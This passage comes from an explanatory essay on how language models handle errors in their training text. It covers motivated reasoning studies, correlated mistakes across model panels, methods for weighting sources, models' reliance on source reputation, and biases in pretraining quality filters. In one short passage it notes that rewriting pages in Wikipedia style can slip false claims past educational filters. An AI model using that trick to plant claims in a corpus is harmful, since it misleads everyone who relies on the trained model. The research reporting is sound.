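People can make all of these errors while wanting only the truth. In motivated reasoning, by contrast, they weigh evidence to reach a conclusion they want for some other reason. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological evidence and distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. An accuracy goal usually made people more careful. In a simulated murder trial, for example, participants who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their opinions were less swayed by whichever evidence came first. Finding out afterwards did not have this effect.

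Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. The bias is in how they search for evidence. Someone who hopes to do well at university, for example, will remember past successes more readily than failures, without noticing that their memory could also have supplied evidence for the opposite view.

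Critics in the 1970s made a fair objection to explaining beliefs by motives, which was that a student who expects to do well may just be drawing a reasonable conclusion from earlier beliefs, whatever the student wants to be true. To show that motives matter, an experimenter has to give people the same evidence and vary only whether they would like what it implies.

Kahan and colleagues (2017) did roughly this with a table of numbers. Participants saw the results of a fictional study of either a skin cream or a gun control law, and had to work out whether the cream or the law had helped. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these invented figures:

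| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in more cities with gun control than without it, but in a smaller share of them, so the figures favour gun control. The real task left out the last column, and it is easy to compare 223 with 107 and get the wrong answer.

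Participants who were good with numbers were better at interpreting data about a skin cream. When the same data were presented as results about gun control, people's interpretations split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their mathematical ability selectively, to protect beliefs tied to their political identity. If that were right, text by clever and well-informed people might be especially unreliable on political subjects.

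The finding about numeracy hasn't held up well. Before making their own attempt, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand counted one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023). One of the failures, Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), did find motivated reasoning in general. Kahan had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues asked about five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes, in a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, which one of the original researchers had agreed was good enough.

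Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate participants did better by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. Stagnaro and colleagues also addressed the objection from the 1970s by controlling for participants' prior beliefs about the policy's effects. With that control, the effect of politics fell only to 8.1 points, and agreement with prior beliefs added another 6 points. Motives and honest misconceptions therefore both seem to matter. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) also found motivated reasoning, but its evidence on whether numeracy affects the direction of the bias was inconclusive.

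A nine-point difference in accuracy is modest in one person, but it can decide a vote. Suppose people in one political camp answer a hard question correctly 54% of the time if the truth suits them and 45% of the time if it doesn't. If they are otherwise independent, the majority answer among 1,001 of them will be right more than 99% of the time in the first case and less than 1% of the time in the second. Carelessness couldn't reverse the result like this, because if some people in the first case tossed a coin instead, average accuracy would fall towards 50% but not below it, and the majority of a large enough group would still be right.

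A rival camp will tend to err in the other direction, so the two camps' errors may cancel out in a corpus with equal amounts of text from each. They won't cancel out if one camp writes more, or if everyone who writes about a subject has the same motive. Nearly all memoirists, for example, want to make themselves look good.

Kunda's account also implies that motivated errors are backed by arguments, unlike a slip of the pen, which appears once and has no support elsewhere in the corpus. If people keep a belief they like only when they can justify it, the false beliefs that survive will come with reasons, favourable examples and replies to objections. People on the same side borrow these from each other, so learning to predict one of their articles makes a model better at predicting the others.

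A model has no party or career to defend, and the evidence so far suggests that it doesn't reason like someone who does. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten mostly small models the materials from four experiments on American political opinion. In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party allegiance moved towards their party's position on it. No model reproduced the human results closely across the experiments. However, several models declined to answer so often that Pate and colleagues had to leave them out of much of the comparison.

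They also cite studies from 2025 in which models did behave somewhat like motivated reasoners after the prompt gave them a political affiliation or an occupation. A model that has learned from partisans should be able to imitate one. But it can also repeat partisans' conclusions without repeating the reasoning that led to them. Whether it repeats those conclusions will depend partly on how training treats errors that many sources share.

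### Errors that follow a rule

Krestnikov's main experiment separated the consistency of errors from their frequency. The training data contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and calculus. Each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

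Krestnikov then added up the probabilities a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that merely reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
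| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model showed a preference for the truth, and only against random errors. The smaller models' low scores don't show a preference for errors, because small models assign probability to wrong solutions that were never in the training data. The scores just below 50% in the last column are also misleading, because the false rules produced slightly shorter solutions and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

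An earlier version of the paper reported a much stronger preference for the truth. It compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, and the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct one in 87% of pairs. But, as with the models trained on several false rules, a model can favour the correct solution in such comparisons just because the wrong ones split the remaining probability. After correcting this, Krestnikov withdrew several claims, including that models reject more complicated false rules more strongly.

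What a model writes still depends on whether the errors in its training data are spread over many wrong answers or concentrated on one. When the 86-million-parameter models had to solve problems by choosing the most probable text, those trained with random errors got 53% right and those trained with a consistent false rule got 36%. A consistent rule gives the same wrong answer to a problem every time, which makes that answer more probable than any single random error would be.

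These models are tiny, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. But the contrast persisted in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct solution's share was 54% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a consistent rule. A test with Wikipedia paragraphs also showed no preference for the truth when the false versions made the same substitutions throughout, such as replacing every mention of France with Japan.

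The one exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. It lost out to the correct solution, whose share was 56% in the largest of the four original models and 63% in the smallest. Krestnikov doesn't know why it lost out, so it would be wrong to conclude that training never filters out a consistent error.

A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than having a single rule. Each problem had many possible wrong answers, and a digit in the problem determined which one appeared in the training data. The larger models could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. When a calculation too complicated for the models to learn determined the wrong answer, the share stayed above 53%. Even in the first case, the correct answer was more probable than the wrong answer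 the digit picked out. In the model with 474 million parameters, for example, it had about 65% of their combined probability.

Motivated errors may well be predictable in a similar way. A reader can often tell a writer's politics from the first few lines of an article, and so predict which mistakes are likely to follow.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Most models learn from much the same web pages, so their errors may be correlated too. Checking one model's answer by asking several others may therefore miss the mistakes they share.

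Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the formula for effective votes gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

At that correlation, adding more models would never bring the total above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

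Shared mistakes also turn up in professional subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right.

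Some of the other models were much weaker than Gemini, with accuracies as low as 57.7%, but that alone doesn't explain the result. The average accuracy was about 75%, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would reach the right verdict about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify it. Some shared errors weren't misconceptions. A few of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models didn't have, and Manrique and colleagues found that one contradicted itself.

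Picking models from different developers is a natural remedy, but it may do less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that check the same claims. If the two wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $r$, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

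$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 4.2%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 3.3%, but halving each checker's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%. A more accurate pair can therefore easily be better than a more diverse one.

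Gorbett and colleagues found those correlations, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. The proportion of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

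A panel of judges can still be useful when its members share many errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

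The strongest evidence for voting across models comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had one model write 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model's own most common answer was right on 11. The answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers was right on 17, which were all the problems where at least one of the 12 solutions was correct. On 674 olympiad problems, the panel raised accuracy from 65.4% to 72.6%.

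Liu attributes the gain to the models making different errors. A wrong calculation can end in almost any number, so models that go wrong separately seldom agree. On the competition problems, the panel was never unanimous about a wrong answer. It was unanimously wrong on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions, where its advantage over the single model was small enough to be due to chance. On a broad test of knowledge with ten options per question, it was unanimously wrong 14% of the time. Models that share a misconception will agree on it, and a fixed list of options makes unrelated mistakes more likely to coincide.

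This is compatible with the Colombian result. Liu mostly compared the panel with repeated answers from one model, which tend to repeat that model's mistakes. Manrique and colleagues compared a vote with the best of 15 models, which is harder to beat. Each legal question also had only three possible wrong answers, and many of the questions depended on knowledge that a model either had or lacked.

Giving some models more weight than others may help, though the results are mixed. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the nine judges, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, had more success with probability forecasts from 15 models, using 160 questions with known outcomes to learn how to combine them. On 94 later questions, the learned combinations were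 more accurate than every individual model and simple averages. The models were still substantially less accurate than the people betting on the same events in a prediction market.

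## Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

In the test on Colombian law, at least one model nearly always had the right answer, but that answer sometimes lost the vote. A vote gives every source the same weight, so a few good sources can lose to many poor ones. Giving better sources more weight would help, if there were a way to tell which ones they are.

For a question with two possible answers and independent sources, the best weights follow from the rules of probability. A source that is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by

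$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A doctor who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer she gives by 9, and someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If two such people disagree with the doctor, they multiply the odds of their answer by $1.5^2 = 2.25$. If both answers seemed equally likely at first, the doctor's is still four times as likely to be right. Six of these people would have to agree to outweigh the doctor. Weighting the three opinions this way gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority vote. Someone who is right only 10% of the time is as useful as the doctor if we know to believe the opposite of what they say.

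### When experts write about what they know

Pretraining also weights sources, but by how much they write. This weighting helps when the people who know a subject best also write the most about it, which Abreu and colleagues call "skill selection". It does harm when a few enthusiasts for a false theory write most of the text about that theory.

Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. A test has equal numbers of medical and legal questions, so each of them alone would get 60%. A model that perfectly copies the mixture of their writing does better or worse than that depending on who wrote what:

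| Share of each field's text written by its own expert | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$ |
| 50% | $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 60\%$ |
| 10% | $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 36\%$ |

The model in the first row outperforms both of its sources without low-temperature sampling. It doesn't need to identify the doctor, because the doctor wrote most of the medical text in its training data.

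Abreu and colleagues give a general condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Write $r_a(x)$ for the chance that $a$ is right on question $x$, and $g_a(x)$ for the share of the text on that question that $a$ wrote. If the model is to outperform both experts, then on average over the test questions

$$E\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

In words, whoever is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes about it. For both fields, the product is $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$ in the first row of the table and $-0.48$ in the last.

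The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The model differs from $a$ only where it has learned from $b$, so its advantage over $a$ is the average of $g_b(r_b - r_a)$. Similarly, its advantage over $b$ is the average of $g_a(r_a - r_b)$. To beat both sources, the model needs both averages to be positive, and the condition is that their sum is positive. But the sum can be positive even when one average is negative. Suppose the doctor has also studied law and gets 85% of legal questions right, while everything else stays as in the first row. The condition still holds easily, at 0.26, but the model now scores 86.75%, which is far better than the lawyer and slightly worse than the doctor's 87.5%.

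To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional world's facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and gave each simulated expert different strengths. They varied how closely the experts stayed within their areas. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of mentioning a fact equalled their chance of being right about it. At the loosest, an expert who knew nothing about an area would still mention a fifth of the facts that came up in that area. Accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to what they knew. With enough experts, it was nearly perfect, even though each knew only 10% of the facts, or 1% in one version.

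Selection can also correct a misconception that most people share, which a vote among people can't. If 90 people each write once that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and ten rheumatologists each write 50 times that it doesn't, about 85% of the statements are right. In real corpora, well-informed people probably write more than misinformed people about rheumatology, but not about whether the Moon landings were faked. Abreu and colleagues assumed in their simulation that people tend to write about what they know, so their results don't show how common that tendency is.

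### Estimating reliability from agreement

When the amount people write is a poor guide, it may still be possible to work out who is reliable from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. They had patient records in mind. A simplified version of the method, for yes-or-no questions, goes like this:

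1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each source's reliability as the share of those guesses it agrees with.
3. Use the reliabilities as weights to calculate how probable each answer is.
4. Re-estimate the reliabilities from these probabilities, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose five clerks have read the notes on six patients and recorded whether each patient smokes.

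| Patient | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Clerks A and B agree with the majority on five of the six patients, C and D on four, and E on three. Their answers therefore multiply the odds by 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1. For patient 6, A and B's "no" gets $5 \times 5 = 25$, while the other three clerks' "yes" gets $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$. The probability that the patient doesn't smoke is 25/29, or 86%, so the method overrules the majority. The other five verdicts stay the same. Re-estimating the reliabilities from the new probabilities gives 95% for A and B, 52% for C and D, and 36% for E. In the next round, the probability that patient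 6 doesn't smoke rises above 99%.

Dawid and Skene's full method also allows for different kinds of error, such as those of a clerk who often overlooks smokers but never records a non-smoker as a smoker. It works for questions with more than two possible answers.

The calculation uses no information from the patients themselves. The table would fit equally well if all six verdicts were reversed and every clerk's reliability were reversed too, giving A and B 5% instead of 95%. The method produces the original verdicts because it starts from the majority vote, and so assumes that the clerks are mostly right.

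The method also assumes that the clerks make their errors independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), a paper on fitting the same model, calls that assumption debatable. If B had copied A's answers, the table would look the same, and the method would have accepted one clerk's judgement over that of three others.

A majority that colludes defeats the method. Suppose clerks A and B work independently and are each right 90% of the time, but C, D and E have all copied a list that is wrong about 40% of the patients. The list always supplies the majority answer, so the three copiers agree with the majority every time, while A and B each agree with it only 58% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1$). The method therefore rates the copiers as infallible and A and B as 58% accurate, and further rounds don't change this. A simple vote would make just as many errors, but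 it wouldn't rate the copiers as infallible.

A and B agree with each other 82% of the time, which suggests that something is wrong, because two independent clerks who were each right 58% of the time would agree only 51% of the time. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses this kind of pattern in people's responses to identify large numbers of adversaries, including ones who cooperate. But the pattern shows only that some of the clerks aren't independent. It would look the same if A and B were the ones colluding and the list were correct.

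### The surprisingly popular answer

Dawid and Skene's method needs many questions to build up a record for each source. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that works on one question. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

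Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. People who say no usually know about Harrisburg and know that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. The average predicted vote for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

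Weighting the votes by confidence didn't correct the error, because both groups were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always succeed, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They compare simplified models of the Philadelphia question and a question about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In each model, people know how many would vote yes if the answer were yes and how many would if it were no, but they don't know which answer is correct.

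| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Would say yes if it were the capital | 95% | 67% |
| Would say yes if it weren't | 67% | 17% |
| Do say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction for "yes" | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence are the same for both cities, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. The predictions, however, differ between the two questions. People aren't sure which of the first two rows applies, so their average prediction always lies between the values in those rows. The actual vote is at one end of that range, so the correct answer always gets more votes than predicted.

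The rule did well in tests, even though real people aren't ideal reasoners. Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on the state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, partly because participants usually predicted a nearly even split on the general knowledge questions, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

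The artworks show how a panel of experts can do worse than its members. Professionals know that most art is cheap, so each leans towards a low price for an unfamiliar work. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

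The rule can't help if nobody has the relevant evidence, or if the evidence is misleading. People who want a particular answer to win can also cheat by predicting that few others will choose it, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honest predictions. Applying the rule to a corpus is harder, because writers rarely mention what they expect other people to say. Phrases such as "contrary to popular belief" are close to such predictions and tend to appear next to the minority's answer, but cranks use them too.

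### Whether models learn which sources to trust

Pretraining could teach a model to rely on some sources more than others without anyone assigning weights to them. A Wikipedia article helps to predict many other texts, while a post on 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation, usually doesn't. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models pick up on such differences in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, and they describe their result as the first clear demonstration of its kind.

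They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about these strings, along with definitions that linked a string to a name. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the second never did. For example, if a definition with the first tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen.

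In the next stage, the model trained on definitions of new strings. These were all correct and came with no questions, so only the tags differed. Afterwards the model was better at answering questions about strings defined with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and increased with model size. It also increased when the tags more accurately indicated which definitions were true, and disappeared when they gave no indication.

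One result doesn't fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly who a string stood for, the model did even better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen. They couldn't explain this result, and it disappeared when they combined the two stages of training. All their data was artificial, so the effect in ordinary pretraining could be stronger, weaker or absent.

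Developers could help a model learn which sources are reliable by labelling each document with its source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding a fixed string to useful documents made a model better at answering questions about them. More recent experiments have added each page's web address during pretraining. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) suggest that this could teach models to separate good sources from bad, but they describe the models trained this way so far as small proofs of concept. Ordinary pretraining mixes documents without such labels, so a model mostly has to infer the source from the style.

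Models seem to have learned something about the reputations of different kinds of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources, such as a government registry and a social media user, and measured how the probabilities changed. The overall ranking put governments first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

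This ranking is based on reputation, since invented sources have no record of being right or wrong. Schuster and colleagues don't claim it is correct. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas the models generally rank newspapers above individuals.

The ranking was also easy to overturn. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's appeared once, all 13 models switched to the social media user's answer, and their preferences moved by 30 percentage points on average. Naming two different users above a single table moved them by only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government. The models responded much more to how often a claim appeared than to how many people made it. This is backwards in terms of effective votes, because repeating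 a table adds no evidence, unlike a second independent witness.

Telling the models to judge the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. In one small model, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Knowing which source is better doesn't guarantee that a model will act on it, either. Ahdritz and Kleiman wrote fictional documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and labelled each with a web address. Every model they tested could say which sources were more trustworthy. They then set three tasks, each with a warning to disregard untrustworthy documents:

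| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when the only source is fan fiction | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Believe *Britannica* over fan fiction | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Leave fan fiction out of a summary that also draws on *Britannica* | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

The figures are failure rates. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, nearly always chose correctly between two conflicting sources. But when its only source was fan fiction, it repeated the fiction almost every time. In one of Gemini's failures, its reasoning included the point that fan fiction isn't a factual source, but its summary still included a grant programme from the story.

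These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times. Newer models still have trouble with a related task. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, web pages that disagreed on contentious questions. About half of the claims in the models' answers were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Asking for a balanced answer made little difference. The test included no unusually bad sources, so it measures whether models acknowledge disagreement, not whether they can judge the quality of a source.

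### Filtering the corpus

Developers make some of the judgements about sources themselves, before pretraining. Most of the web is text that few people would want a model to learn from, such as spam, repeated legal notices and lists of products, so developers filter out much of it. Some filters apply simple rules, such as rules about how long a page is or how often it repeats itself. Others use a classifier, a small program that scores each page for quality.

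OpenAI used a classifier to filter web pages for training GPT-3, its flagship model of 2020. The developers gave the classifier examples of text they considered good, from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended, along with a random sample of the web. It learned which words and phrases distinguished the good examples from the random ones, then scored other pages by how much they resembled the good examples.

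Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, got higher scores. Each effect was modest. Doubling local house prices, for example, went with a rise of one percentage point in the average score. Together, the factors they measured explained only about 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a bigger difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than ones about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points.

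The filter gave similar scores to articles from professional news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and from those they rate as unreliable. This makes sense, because the filter favours text that reads like journalism, and unreliable journalism reads that way too. It also rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. For essays from an English test, the assigned topic predicted the filter's score much better than the examiners' marks did.

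Later studies have found similar preferences in other filters. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to test whose text ten filters would remove. When the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages were discarded, a copy of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower. The results also depended on which examples of good text a filter was trained on. Filters trained on pages that Reddit or Wikipedia links to favoured news, while those trained on Wikipedia itself favoured subjects it covers well, such as science and entertainment. Contrary to some expectations, the filters scored individuals' pages higher than organisations', and there was no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

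In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 16 filters and found that most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language. If a filter removes a group's writing, it also removes whatever that group knows better than anyone else. A home inspector's website may be badly written but still be one of the best sources on damp.

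Filters still improve models, though perhaps not for the reason their designers intended. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that they work by discarding the worst text, and that the text they keep doesn't closely resemble the good examples. A filter can therefore be useful for removing bad text but poor at identifying which of two readable articles is right.

Many newer filters select pages for educational value instead of resemblance to chosen examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of web pages, the developers had Meta's Llama 3 score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 according to written criteria. They then trained a much smaller model to predict those scores, because running Llama 3 on the whole web would cost too much. The filter typically keeps only pages that score 3 or more.

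*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three filters of this kind on 100,000 web pages that another model had rewritten in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The rewriting raised the average score on all three filters and moved between 5% and just over 7% of the pages from a score of 2 or lower to a pass. Anyone who wants to get a false claim into a corpus can rewrite a page in the same way.

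The scores that the filters were trained to imitate were partly to blame. When human annotators applied the same criteria to 100 pages, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a version of Llama 3. The usual gap is probably smaller, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked the pages from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

Developers need a standard of quality before they can build a filter. OpenAI's developers chose Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit, and their filter could only extend that choice to other pages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes filters in which a model interprets a definition of quality written by a person. The model's interpretation depends on its own pretraining text, which may also have been filtered. Llama 3's developers, for example, used a classifier to choose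 the text it learned from. Developers can also compare filters by training a model on the output of each and seeing which model scores best on tests. Deas and colleagues note that most research judges quality this way, using tests that draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions. Text then counts as good if it raises a model's scores, so the people who wrote the answer keys set the standard of quality.

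## Drawing conclusions that no source stated

Voting and weighting can only choose among answers already given. If no source in the corpus has the right answer, a model has to reach it another way, for example by combining facts from different sources. A detective can similarly name a culprit whom no witness suspected. But on one influential view in philosophy, nobody can learn from a speaker what the speaker doesn't know, and some critics make a similar claim about language models.

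### Learning from a speaker who doesn't know

The transmission view of testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates it, has two parts. If a speaker knows something, a hearer who believes it on the speaker's word, and has no good reason to doubt it, comes to know it too. And a hearer can come to know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Defenders compare testimony to memory, since people can't know something by remembering it if they never knew it before. *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission* (Graham and Bachman, 2019) compares testimony to a bar tab, which a friend can't pay for you if he has no money either.

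The second part would imply that if a chatbot has no beliefs, and therefore knows nothing, nobody could ever learn anything by taking its word.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey published the best-known counterexample in 1999. In it, Mrs. Smith teaches at a Catholic school that requires its teachers to cover evolution and keep their opinions to themselves. She reads reliable sources, writes reliable notes and teaches from them. But she is a devout creationist who doesn't believe the theory, so she doesn't know that it is true. Lackey argues that Mrs. Smith's pupils can still come to know it from her.

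One reply is that the biologists whose work Mrs. Smith read knew that the theory was true, and their knowledge reached the pupils through her even though she lacked it herself. This reply gives up the claim that every speaker must know what she passes on, and keeps only the claim that somebody earlier in the chain must know it.

Peter Graham changed the story to avoid this problem. Mr. Jones, another creationist who teaches evolution because his job requires it, finds a fossil on a school trip. He works out from the theory that the animal lived there millions of years ago and tells the children, though he doesn't believe it himself. Nobody earlier in the chain knew this about the animal, so the children are the first to know it. Tyler Burge answers that the knowledge was spread along the chain, because other people knew what fossils show and Mr. Jones applied it to the one he found.

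Robert Audi and Elizabeth Fricker have argued that the pupils are treating what their teacher says as a reliable sign, as a farmer might treat the behaviour of his cows as a sign of rain, rather than relying on her word. But the pupils' state of mind would be the same if their teacher believed in evolution, so it is hard to see why they would be relying on her word in that case but not in this one. Fricker and Paul Faulkner also argue that the pupils assume their teacher knows what she is talking about, and that a belief resting on a false assumption isn't knowledge. But a belief can rest on a false assumption and still be knowledge. A man whose watch shows 2:58 when it is 2:57 still knows that he isn't late for a meeting at seven.

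Some defenders reserve the phrase "testimonial knowledge" for knowledge that the speaker had. This makes the principle true by definition, but it leaves open whether Mrs. Smith's pupils know anything about evolution.

The most plausible version of the transmission view is therefore a weak one, which requires only that the materials for the knowledge be somewhere in the chain. Even this version has trouble with some of Lackey's stranger cases. In one, brain damage makes Bertha mistake deer for horses, and also makes her lie so consistently that she reports each of these "horses" as a deer. Her reports of deer are nearly always right, though she never believes them. Lackey concludes that the reliability of a speaker's statements matters, not the speaker's beliefs.

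If she is right, people could learn from a model that has no beliefs. Her example doesn't show that they do, because she assumes that Mrs. Smith's notes are reliable, whereas a model's reliability has to be established. The pupils also learn only what biologists had already worked out. Mr. Jones's fossil is a better example on this point, and it suggests that a system built from testimony can produce something new if different people supply the parts.

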